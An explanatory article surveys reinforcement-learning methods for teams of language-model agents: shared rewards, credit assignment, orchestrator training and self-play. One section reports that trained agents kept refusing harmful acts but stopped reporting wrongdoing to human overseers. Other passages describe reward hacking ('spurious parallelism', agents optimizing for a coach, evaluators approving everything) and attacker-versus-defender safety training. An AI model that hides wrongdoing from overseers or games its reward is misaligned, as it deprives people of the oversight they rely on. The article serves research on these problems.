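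| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

The organisation beat the ordinary single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks. But where it won and the comparison was available, a single agent with equal tokens recovered about four fifths of the total gain. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the eight separate agents came within a point of the organisation. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore comes from doing more computation. JobBench is the clearest exception in the table, probably because its tasks are easier to divide. For finding a fact, eight separate attempts are better, since one of them often succeeds and the selector can pick the right answer.

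More hires did not always help. On the proofs, organisations with up to four hires scored 45.2%, above the 39.0% with eight. On the hard SWE-Bench tasks, two hires raised the score to 35.3%, but eight lowered it below the single agent's score. On Terminal-Bench, organisations of every size did worse than one agent. Coding may be harder to divide among agents because the parts of a program depend on one another, so one agent's change can break another's work.

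The organisation's main advantage was speed. Zarov and colleagues calculated how long each method would take at a standard rate of 50 output tokens per second, adding the time for reading and for using tools. This "derived latency" excludes delays from a busy server. A single agent with the same number of tokens needed about three times as long as the organisation, for example 132 minutes per proof instead of 48. The separate agents took about 1.8 times as long as the organisation, because the selector had to wait for the slowest of them and then read all eight attempts.

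Training seems to have helped the model use an organisation. Nemotron 3 Super, which Nvidia trained from the same base model, and another model, Inkling Small, were given the same tools and up to eight hires. Each scored lower than it did alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Zarov and colleagues caution that these models may have done worse only because the tools were unfamiliar. The researchers also lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same environments for comparison. Their experiment therefore shows that a shared reward is enough to train a useful team, but not that it works better than using the same resources to train one agent.

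Other tests of agent teams have had mixed results. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on a coding benchmark, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the scores differed significantly in only one of the four comparisons. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) found much larger benefits on tasks where one agent's breakthrough can help the rest. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar problems, a team that shared a directory solved as many tasks as four times that number of independent agents. A team of four also shrank a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human solution. Independent agents could still do better when computing power was limited or when there was no clear measure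 of progress.

### How the organisations changed during training

Early in Avalon's training, every specialist typically reported to the CEO. Later, the CEO often hired a lead engineer too. In environments where agents built software from scratch, lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. They used tools for production work twice as often as other specialists and spent only 6.5% of their tool calls on coordination, against 31% for the others, so they were not managers in the usual sense. The CEO followed the team's progress mostly by reading the lead's record.

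The plans changed accordingly. The share that divided the program into components, one for each agent, fell from 71% to 36%. The share in which one agent wrote most of the code while others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%.

The share of organisations in which at least one agent reviewed another's work also rose, from 40% to 67%, although the reward included nothing for reviewing. Zarov and colleagues did not test whether these reviews improved the results. A collective reward gives a reviewer some reason to be accurate, since approving a bug lowers the reviewer's own reward. By contrast, in the CoMAS variant that rewarded evaluators for agreeing with one another, the agents learned to approve everything.

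The agents also offered each other more help as training went on. A specialist planned or offered to help a teammate in about 10% of attempts at the start of training and nearly 60% near the end. Coordination took up 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. The large teams with the best scores spent 15–20% of their time coordinating, so the typical large team may have spent too much.

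### Agents that refuse to do harm but stop reporting it

Zarov and colleagues tested versions of the model from different points in training in three simulated scenarios, running each scenario 30 times per version. In the first, agents could revoke a human committee's control over them. In the second, engineers faced pressure to sign a doctored safety report. In the third, agents urged one another to join a cyberattack to pass an evaluation.

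The refusals were nearly universal. No agent took control or joined the attack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign at every stage of training. Reports to humans were a different matter:

| Scenario | What the figure counts | Step 50 | Lowest level | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | Runs with a concern filed to an independent inspector | 100% | at most 7%, from step 100 onwards | at most 7% |
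| Cyberattack | Runs with a report to the evaluations team | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Doctored safety report | Engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 36–38%, around steps 165–170 | 53% |

The decline lasted in two scenarios. In the third, the rate fell, returned to 68% at step 190 and then declined again. The agents still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, one or more agents considered alerting the evaluations team in at least 97% of runs up to step 180, although by then hardly any actually alerted it. The share of runs in which an agent considered doing so was down to 70% at step 200.

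Zarov and colleagues suggest that the model became insular because training never rewarded it for reporting to anyone outside the organisation, but they did not test this explanation. A comparison with a model trained on the same tasks as a single agent would help, since the decline might come mostly from long training on demanding tasks rather than from collective rewards. Earlier research found that single agents also report wrongdoing less when their task is more complex or when they have alternatives to reporting.

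Refusing without reporting is worrying whatever the cause, because the agent that refuses stays out of the attack but doesn't warn anyone that other agents are carrying it out. Zarov and colleagues plan to reward external reporting. They will need a way to tell justified reports from unjustified ones, because rewarding every report would encourage false alarms.

Training on a shared reward did not make the model more cooperative in general. In one game, each agent decided how much of its money to put into a common pool that benefited everyone. Contributions were 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and about 51% at the end. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. In a stag hunt, eight agents each chose between a safe payoff and a larger one that required six of them to cooperate. The share that cooperated fell from 98% to 56%. In their reasoning,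 the agents focused more on the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but their language did not become more openly selfish. This may be because teammates in training always had the same reward, so the model got little practice deciding whether to trust someone with a different one.

### Training only the agent in charge

The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), by the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI, describes a more cautious design. An orchestrator divides a task among sub-agents that work in parallel, and only the orchestrator learns. The sub-agents are frozen copies from earlier in training, and the orchestrator treats their output only as information.

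The Kimi Team gives two reasons for freezing the sub-agents. A team's result is weak evidence of how well any one member did, since a sub-agent can make a mistake even when the final answer is correct, or do excellent work when it is wrong. Training all the agents together was also likely to be unstable. Freezing the sub-agents removes both problems, much as freezing the window's agent would have simplified the thermostat's task. But the sub-agents then never learn to work with the orchestrator.

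The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf measures how well the orchestrator completed the whole task, r_parallel rewards it for launching sub-agents, and r_finish rewards it for subtasks the sub-agents completed. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two added terms.

To illustrate the effect of the added terms, suppose that early in training the orchestrator earns an average of 0.5 for performance when it works alone but only 0.4 when it delegates, because it isn't yet good at dividing tasks. Launching sub-agents adds 0.2, and having them all finish real subtasks adds another 0.2.

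| Behaviour | Performance only | With the launch reward | With both added rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Works alone and launches idle sub-agents | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Delegates real subtasks | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

With the performance reward alone, training favours working alone, so the orchestrator never practises delegating enough to become good at it. The Kimi Team calls this "serial collapse". The launch reward prevents it but can lead to a form of reward hacking called "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator launches sub-agents without giving them meaningful work. The finish reward makes real delegation the best choice, but an orchestrator could still collect it by handing out trivial subtasks. The Kimi Team therefore gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that by the end of training, delegating increases the orchestrator's reward only if it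 improves the results. Avalon's penalty for hiring too few specialists has a similar purpose to the launch reward.

The Kimi Team also limits the length of an attempt by counting "critical steps", which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to hand out 30 steps of work and another to combine the results. The total is 12 critical steps if three sub-agents take 10 steps each, but 30 if one takes 28 and the others take 1 each, in which case delegating has gained almost nothing. On tasks requiring wide searches, the finished system was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%.

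Other developers train orchestrators and sub-agents together but treat the two roles differently. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one such method, a version of GRPO called M-GRPO. One difficulty it addresses is that the main agent works continuously while sub-agents work only when called, and the number of calls varies by task. According to Zarov and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash keeps the team's outcome reward but adds a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay.

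### Comparing like with like

GRPO judges an attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same prompt. *Stronger-MAS* explains that this doesn't work for individual replies within a team, because the prompts differ by role and by turn. A programmer and a tester have different instructions, and even two programmers face different prompts by their second turn, because each sees the results of a different first turn.

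Suppose four copies of a programming agent each revise a different first draft. Two start from good drafts and score 0.9 after trivial changes. The other two start from badly broken drafts. One of these makes an excellent repair and scores 0.4, while the other does little and scores 0.1. The group's average is 0.575, so the excellent repair gets a normalized advantage of about −0.5. Training discourages the best work in the group because it started from a worse draft.

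The method in *Stronger-MAS*, called AT-GRPO, makes the agents in each comparison start from the same point. PettingLLMs, the project's software documentation, describes the procedure:

1. The first agent produces several alternative replies to the same prompt.
2. The system carries out each reply in the environment and calculates its reward.
3. It selects the reply with the highest reward and copies the resulting state to all the parallel runs.
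4. The next agent produces its alternatives from that shared state, and the process repeats for each agent and turn.

In the example, the broken draft would now have its own group of four repairs. If they scored 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the best repair would get an advantage of about +1.7 instead of −0.5.

The systems in *s³* and *Avalon-M1* avoid the problem differently, by comparing whole teams that started from the same task. These comparisons are fair, but they don't show which turn made the difference, so it takes many training attempts to find out. Zarov and colleagues expect this to get harder with longer tasks and larger teams, and they doubt that a flat reward alone would work for hundreds of agents. AT-GRPO gives more precise feedback on each reply, but it needs a meaningful reward after every turn. A test suite can provide one for a half-finished program, but the value of an early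 question in a negotiation may not be clear until the end. Because AT-GRPO keeps only the best reply, later agents also practise on better work than their teammates will usually give them in deployment.

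## Working out what each agent contributed

Suppose a software team consists of a researcher agent that reads documentation, a coder agent that writes the program and a reviewer agent that corrects it. The developer tries every possible version of the team on many tasks and records how often the program passes its tests:

| Team | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Researcher alone | 0 |
| Coder alone | 0.40 |
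| Reviewer alone | 0 |
| Researcher and coder | 0.75 |
| Researcher and reviewer | 0.10 |
| Coder and reviewer | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.80 |

Under a team reward, all three agents get 1 when the program passes and 0 when it fails, although the coder matters more than the reviewer. Avalon-M1's flat reward still produced a useful organisation, but training may need many attempts to work out what each agent contributed.

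### Why a shared reward is noisy

Early in training, the reviewer may approve some programs without reading them, which has the same effect as having no reviewer. The reviewer has to learn that real reviews raise the success rate from 75% to 80%, but each attempt yields only a 1 or a 0, which depends mostly on the researcher and the coder. The five-point gap reaches twice its standard error (the typical size of a gap due to chance) after about 560 attempts with a real review and 560 without one. The researcher's contribution, which raises the rate from 50% to 80%, reaches the same threshold after about 18 attempts of each kind.

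The developer could also run the tests just before each review, and reward the reviewer with the result after the review minus the result before it. If reviews fix 5% of programs and never break one, this difference is 1 for 5% of attempts and 0 for the rest. About 76 attempts are then enough, because the subtraction removes the random variation caused by the researcher and the coder.

The subtraction doesn't change what the reviewer learns on average, as long as the subtracted number doesn't depend on the reviewer's own action. Call that number the baseline, b. Let π(a) be the probability that an agent takes action a, and let ∇ stand for the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises a quantity fastest. Since π(a) × ∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a), the baseline's average effect on a policy gradient update is:

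sum over a of π(a) × ∇log π(a) × b = b × ∇(sum over a of π(a)) = b × ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities always add up to 1, so no change to the weights can raise all of them. The baseline's effects on the different actions therefore cancel out.

### Difference rewards and Shapley values

An agent's difference reward is the team's result minus the result without that agent:

Dᵢ = v(whole team) − v(whole team without i)

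This gives the researcher 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, the coder 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and the reviewer 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05. The total is 1.05, more than the team's 0.8, because the researcher and the coder each get full credit for successes that needed both of them. Difference rewards are therefore no good for dividing a fixed sum, such as a fee. They are useful for training, and for deciding whether a five-point improvement justifies the cost of a reviewer. (Some auctions set payments by a similar subtraction.)

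The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides a team's total reward among its agents. Each agent's share is the average amount it adds when it joins the team, taken over every possible order in which the agents could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | Researcher adds | Coder adds | Reviewer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, coder, reviewer | 0 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
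| Researcher, reviewer, coder | 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Coder, researcher, reviewer | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Coder, reviewer, researcher | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Reviewer, researcher, coder | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Reviewer, coder, researcher | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.175** | **0.575** | **0.05** |

The averages add up to exactly 0.8. Agents that contribute equally get equal shares, and an agent that never adds anything gets nothing.

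Shapley values also handle duplicated work better than difference rewards do. If two researchers both find the one fact that a task requires, removing either changes nothing, so both get a difference reward of 0. Each gets a Shapley value of 0.5, because each arrives first in half the orders. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) calls this problem mutual masking and uses Shapley values to reduce it, although it divides credit among several attempts by one model instead of among separate agents.

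The drawback of these methods is the computation they require. Difference rewards need one rerun per agent, and exact Shapley values need 2ⁿ versions of a team of n agents, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment. That is 8 versions for three agents, 512 for nine and over a million for twenty. Each version also needs many runs if the results are as noisy as those above.

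Earlier researchers avoided reruns by training a second network to predict the team's result. COMA, a 2018 method, did this for agents with a short list of possible moves. The network estimated the value of each move an agent could have made while the other agents' moves stayed fixed, and the average of these estimates served as the baseline. A language model could send too many different messages to list, so the 2026 methods estimate contributions in other ways.

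### Why a fair share can mislead an agent

In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) give the clearest account of which signals are safe to train on. They prove that once agents interact, no single number per agent can account for the value of every possible group. In the example, the researcher adds nothing alone, 0.1 when joining the reviewer, 0.35 when joining the coder and 0.3 when joining both. If leaving an agent out means deleting it, only its contribution to the whole team, here 0.3, is guaranteed to push training towards better team results.

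Shapley values also count an agent's contribution to smaller teams, so they can reward a change that makes the whole team worse. Suppose the researcher starts writing longer notes, from which the reviewer can piece together a program without a coder. The success rate of that pair rises from 0.1 to 0.4. But the coder finds the notes harder to use, so the success rate falls to 0.7 for the researcher and coder and to 0.75 for the whole team. The researcher's Shapley value rises from 0.175 to 0.2, so training on it would encourage the longer notes. The difference reward falls from 0.3 to 0.25, which is the right response because the developer will never deploy the team without a coder.

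Ben-Gal and Tong mainly study systems in which several agents answer the same question, a router picks one answer to deploy, and only that answer is graded. The obvious alternative to a shared reward is to reward only the agent whose answer the router picked. Suppose the router picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's the other 20%. The table gives averages, counting a correct answer as 1.

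| Who is right | Shared reward | Agent 1's reward if only the selected agent earns | Agent 1's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

When both agents are right, agent 1 adds nothing, because agent 2 would have supplied a correct answer anyway. Yet agent 1 still receives 0.8 for being selected. Rewarding only the selected agent teaches agents to get selected, which they can do by taking selections from an equally good agent. The two researchers prove that the resulting bias in training comes exactly from the reward an agent takes from its competitors. The bias disappears if the router ignores the content of the answers. A shared reward has no such bias, so a contribution signal can improve on it only by being less noisy.

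### The nine-agent experiment

If nine agents answer a mathematics problem, five of them correctly, and a router picks one answer at random, the expected result is 5/9, or 0.556. Without one of the correct agents it would be 4/8, so that agent's contribution is +0.056. Without an agent that answered incorrectly it would be 5/8, so that agent's contribution is −0.069. A shared reward doesn't reflect this small difference, because all nine agents get 1 if the router picks a correct answer and 0 if it doesn't.

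Calculating the contributions this way requires knowing which answers are right, but only one has a grade. The estimate therefore treats an answer as more likely to be correct if more of the other answers match it, then uses the one grade to correct for errors, without running any agent again. For one of the roles, the noise in this estimate before training was 41% of the noise in the shared reward with three agents, 15% with six and 9% with nine.

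Ben-Gal and Tong recorded their predictions, then trained 21 teams of nine small Llama agents for 500 updates each. The learning rate sets the size of each update. Within each team, otherwise identical copies of an agent learned from different signals, so chance events in the team's training affected all of the copies. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy over the untrained agent, and a copy counts as collapsed if its accuracy ended more than five points below the untrained agent's.

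| Learning rate | Gain, shared reward | Gain, selected agent only | Gain, contribution | Collapsed (shared / selected / contribution) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 | 0 / 0 / 0 of 10 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 | 0 / 0 / 0 of 10 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 | 4 / 1 / 0 of 10 |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 | 6 / 3 / 3 of 6 |

At the three lower rates, the contribution signal beat the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. Its lead over rewarding only the selected agent was not statistically significant, but the random router had removed the bias that makes rewarding only the selected agent risky.

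With three agents, the contribution estimate no longer helped. Over seven runs, gains averaged 4.6 points with the shared reward and 3.4 with the estimate. The estimate can also be noisier than the shared reward, because its correction divides by the probability that the router picks an answer. If a confident router picks an answer 1% of the time, the correction multiplies that answer's error by 100. With a learned router, the estimate ended up about 15 times as noisy. A revised version without that division was less noisy than the shared reward, but became noisier again under GRPO's usual rescaling. The nine agents never communicated, so the experiment is weak evidence about teams whose members do, like the researcher, coder and reviewer.

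### Running the team without one member

Counterfactual credit policy optimization (CCPO) applies the difference reward to agents that depend on each other. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a Thinker, which writes out reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and gives the answer. The Solver also answers each problem without the Thinker. The Thinker's raw credit is the joint result minus this solo result. With scores of 1 and 0, the Thinker gets +1 if the Solver is correct only with its reasoning, 0 if the result is the same either way, and −1 if the Solver is correct only without it. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to grade, so the Solver's reward combines the joint and solo results. An ordinary optimizer such as GRPO then trains both agents.

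The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

Across all tests, CCPO beat the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons. With another optimizer, GSPO, it won 7, lost 5 and tied 3. Each result comes from a single run, and CCPO used more computation because of the extra solo answers, so the advantage is plausible but small.

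One reason may be that the Solver's two answers are separate samples. In the reviewer example, the subtraction worked so well because both test results came from the same program. If the team had started from scratch without the reviewer, the subtraction would have added the second run's luck instead of cancelling the first's, raising the variance of the reward from 0.16 to 0.35. A solo run still shows whether a problem was easy, but GRPO's baseline already corrects for that. Li, Tian and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the subtraction doesn't bias training, but that it reduces noise only if the solo result is a good enough baseline.

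They also tested a method that uses less compute, in which the two agents grade themselves and each other. Each agent's reward still depends mainly on an external check of whether the answer was right, and the grades adjust it only slightly. This method did about as well as CCPO.

A method with "Shapley" in its name may not compute Shapley values. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a system with a planner and several workers, and gives the full Shapley formula. To limit computation, however, SHARP calculates each worker's credit by comparing the results with and without that worker's contribution, which is a difference reward. The planner gets a share of its workers' average positive credit. SHARP adds these credits to a team reward and a reward for valid tool use. It averaged 32.6 on four benchmarks, against 30.8 for an earlier system with only a team reward. But if two workers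 found the same fact, both would get zero credit, and so would their planner.

### Asking a model who was responsible

A model that reads the record of an attempt can assign credit without rerunning it. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) calls such a model a coach. For every action, the coach reads the agent's role, what the agent had seen, what it did and what the tools returned, then gives a score from 0 to 10. Suppose a data engineer agent fails to save a file, and the modelling agent after it stops with a "file not found" error. A team reward would penalize both. Because the record shows that the file was missing, the coach gives the data engineer a low score and does not penalize the modelling agent.

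They trained teams of three small agents with Gemini 2.5 models as coaches. On competition mathematics, accuracy rose by between 5.0 and 17.5 points. On data science tasks, the success rate changed like this:

| Type of task | Before training | After 11 passes through the data | After 21 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (predicting a category) | 43.8% | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| Regression (predicting a number) | 62.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
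| All | 50.0% | 66.7% | 58.3% |

Li, Ren and Yan report the best checkpoint from a single training run, which had four more successes than the untrained team in 24 evaluation runs on six tasks. The results show that a coach can train a team, but not that coaching works better than a shared reward.

The later decline may be related to a bias in the coach's scores. The coach scored every agent higher on regression tasks, by 0.5 to 1.8 points on average. A short post about the project, *How to train any multiagent systems end-to-end from AI feedback*, says the agents "optimized for the coach, not the task." But the agents could not choose their tasks, so the cause may lie in how training used the scores. Training compared each action with all the others in the batch. If ordinary work scores 7 on regression and 5.5 on classification, the average is 6.25, so training reinforces ordinary work on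 regression and discourages it on classification. Comparing actions only within the same type of task would remove that bias, though not others.

*LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit in words. A central critic model reads the full transcripts of several attempts and describes how each agent helped or hurt the result. In the cooking game Overcooked, for instance, one player's feedback might be that its partner was waiting for an ingredient. A second model turns each description into a proposed change to that agent's instructions, and further model calls merge the proposals and rewrite the instructions. The weights stay the same, so a company that rents its model can also use this method.

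The method came first in all twelve tests. It beat the next-best method by 1.1 points on questions that require combining several facts (60.2% against 59.1%) and by 3.1 points on programming (73.2% against 70.1%). In a game where 20 pistons have to roll a ball together, it scored 22.9 against 14.3. Performance fell when the critic gave all the agents the same general feedback. In one programming team, two agents that started with the same role came to divide the work, one writing code and the other reviewing it. The tests used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, so the size of these gains may not carry over to current models. With large teams, collecting more attempts eventually stopped helping, and Yao and colleagues expect problems on tasks with hundreds of steps.

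Zhang shows that a critic that reads only transcripts has a more basic limit, because a transcript may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent restarts a server in half of its attempts, for a reason the transcript omits, and every attempt succeeds. If the restarts rescued attempts that would have failed, and restarting would have made no difference in the other half, the average effect of restarting is +0.5. If the restarts were unnecessary, and restarting would have ruined the other half, the average effect is −0.5. The transcripts are identical in both cases. The coach has an advantage because it also sees files and error messages, and a developer who can restore the server's earlier state can try both restarting and not restarting.

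### From later messages to individual words

All these numerical methods give an agent one score for a whole reply, or at best for one action. When a reviewer points out a multiplication error, the message identifies the faulty step, but that information is lost if a developer reduces the message to a score. OPSD4MAS (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation*) uses such messages to give separate credit to every token.

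In one of their examples, a team needs to factor 2,123, and an agent writes that it equals 13 × 163. A later message points out that 13 × 163 is 2,119 and that the right factors are 11 and 193. The method works as follows:

1. An outside model reads up to four later replies and extracts individual facts, such as this correction.
2. A first filter ranks the facts by whether attempts that followed them did better than attempts that contradicted them.
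3. A second filter removes one fact at a time and checks how the probabilities of the words in the original reply change. It keeps a fact if the fact makes the words of a successful reply more likely, or those of an unsuccessful reply less likely.
4. The same model that wrote the reply now calculates the probability of each token twice, once with the remaining facts in view and once without them. The token's credit is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second.
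5. Training adds this credit to the usual GRPO signal and reduces its weight over time.

If the extracted facts cut the probability of the token "163" from 60% to 6%, its credit is ln(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3. A correct token whose probability doubles gets +0.7. Training can then discourage the wrong factor without discouraging the sound algebra around it. The agents no longer need the facts in deployment.

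On six mathematics benchmarks, teams of Qwen3-4B agents averaged 64.3%, against 55.5% for GRPO with a reward for the team's result. CoMAS, which turns discussion between agents into rewards, averaged 55.9%. But the gain depended heavily on filtering, as the averages on three competition tests show:

| What the model saw when assigning credit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (GRPO only) | 49.6% |
| The later messages themselves | 33.2% |
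| Extracted facts, unfiltered | 42.6% |
| Facts after the first filter | 43.0% |
| Facts after both filters | 64.9% |

Using the messages carelessly was much worse than ignoring them. The first filter added little, and one published case helps explain why. An agent proposed a formula for a sequence that gave −7/13 for the first term, which should have been 1. The first filter still gave the formula a perfect score because the attempts that followed it happened to do better, but the second filter rejected it.

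Wang and colleagues tested only mathematics and one small model, and an outside model did some of the work. The agent that sent the correction gets no special credit for it. Zhang lists credit for useful messages as an open problem, and OPSD4MAS solves only the part about how the recipient should learn from them. *MAS-OPD* (2026) gives token-level credit to help agents specialise. It compares the training signal for a token under the agent's own role with the signal under another role.

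### When the effort pays

For some tasks, individual credit adds nothing. In the number-sorting exercise, removing any agent would have turned a success into a failure, so every difference reward would have equalled the team reward. (The individual rewards that failed there were not difference rewards.)

When contributions do differ, measuring them should be compared with simply running more attempts. Measuring the difference rewards of eight specialists takes nine runs, one with everybody and one without each specialist. Nine ordinary attempts would take about as much compute and cut the variance of an averaged update to a ninth. The reruns are worthwhile only if they cut the variance by more than that, and fresh reruns may not cut it at all. The nine-agent experiment succeeded because it computed its estimates from answers the agents had already written, which took almost no extra compute.

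Freezing the sub-agents, as the Kimi Team did, avoids most of the problem when only the orchestrator needs to learn. Otherwise, individual credit is best suited to teams with many members, where one agent's work is hard to see in the result, and to tasks that allow a quick check partway through, such as running the tests before and after a review. A coach is better suited to long tasks that rarely succeed, but the developer then has to watch for biases in the coach's scores.

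The evidence for all of this is still limited. Zhang checked 27 papers on agents for repeated training runs, and only nine reported them. The experiments above mostly used small models on mathematics problems with known answers, and nobody appears to have compared a flat team reward with individual credit on tasks as long as Avalon-M1's.

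## Rewards when agents' interests differ

Agents on a team all gain from the same result. Agents that act for different people each have their own reward, and one agent's gain may be another's loss. If the conflict takes the form of a game, the developer doesn't need a human judge because the rules determine who won. The opponent determines how hard it is to win.

### Learning by self-play

In a zero-sum game the players' rewards add up to zero, for example +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on three such games: noughts and crosses, a very small version of poker and a simple negotiation. Each model played both sides, so its opponent improved whenever it did.

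When one model plays both sides of a game, its advantage (the reward minus a baseline) is harder to calculate because one side may be easier to win from. Suppose a win earns +1, a loss earns −1, and the player who moves first wins 70% of games and loses the rest. The first player's average reward is +0.4, and the second player's is −0.4. Liu and colleagues keep a separate baseline for each role in each game, so a win gives the first player an advantage of +0.6 and the second player +1.4. Without these baselines, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on general reasoning tests fell to 40%, compared with 47% when the baselines were used.

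The games contained no school mathematics or science, yet scores on those subjects rose. The table gives average percentages on eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before | After imitating 25,000 expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

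Base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, gained the most. The other two models gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Some of the base models' improvement may therefore come from practice at working through a question and giving a usable answer, which other kinds of training also provide.

Training against a changing opponent also seems to matter. When the model trained against a fixed Gemini model, its win rate rose from 0 to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than in self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that it was learning to exploit that opponent's patterns of play. In self-play, its win rate against a slightly earlier version of itself stayed near 50%, so it always had more to learn.

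The researchers also used GPT-4.1 to look for reasoning habits that carried over from games to mathematics. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. Self-play helped less with negotiation. The model trained on all three games won 33.2% of its negotiations against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while an ordinary instruction-tuned model without this training won 46.2%.

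### Attackers and defenders

Safety researchers use a similar contest to make models harder to misuse. An attacker model writes prompts meant to draw a harmful answer from a defender model, and both learn from the outcome. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compared this co-training with training only one side. A defender that trained alone against fixed attacks soon resisted nearly all of them, but did worse on unfamiliar ones. When an attacker trained alone, its prompts drifted away from the harmful requests it was supposed to rephrase. The co-trained defender improved more slowly but became more robust.

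The contest isn't quite zero-sum, since a defender could beat every attacker by refusing every request, including harmless ones. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also argues against using one set of weights for both roles, because a model that learns to refuse as a defender can start refusing to write attacks as an attacker. The paper therefore trains two separate models. A stronger attacker also seems to help. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a defender became more robust when it trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker than against a 7-billion-parameter one, with almost no effect on its general abilities.

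These results support Jaques's view that safety training should treat users as agents who respond. But training against an attacker model prepares the defender only for the kinds of attack the attacker finds.

### Social games with a verifiable result

Many interactions between agents involve conversation, which a judge usually has to score. Some party games need no judge, because players win or lose by talking but the rules determine the result. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used three games with hidden roles. In Werewolves, for instance, four villagers try to identify two werewolves through discussion and vote them out, while the werewolves, who know each other's identity, pretend to be villagers.

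Their model, Qwen3-4B, first imitated turns from games that stronger models had won. It then trained with GRPO, playing each starting position eight times. The reward depended on whether its side won, with a penalty for unreadable actions. The model controlled one player, frozen copies of it played its teammates, and the much larger Gemma-3-27B played the other side. In the tests, the model controlled a whole side. The table gives its win rates against Gemma-3-27B.

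| Qwen3-4B | Three trained games | Three held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| With a strategy guide written by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 updates of reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| After 240 updates | 85.6% | 44.7% |

The gain on trained games is reliable, because it was large every time the training was repeated. The rise from 39% to 54% on held-out games is less certain, because He and colleagues picked the checkpoint that did best on those games. A second run had fallen back to 38.1% after 180 updates, and ten runs with a lighter training recipe averaged 45.8%.

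Self-play did worse here than training against a fixed opponent, the opposite of the result in *SPIRAL*. When one model controlled both sides, its held-out win rate reached only 42.8% before training broke down at around 90 updates. The advantage of self-play may not extend beyond simple two-player games.

What the model learned depended on which side it played, and on the majority side it learned to coordinate. The share of its votes that went to a hidden player rose from 63% after imitation to 82% in the trained games. All the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, up from 15, and they won 36 of those 37. The skill also carried over to games against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent the model had never met, where the majority side's win rate rose from 40.8% to 57.2%.

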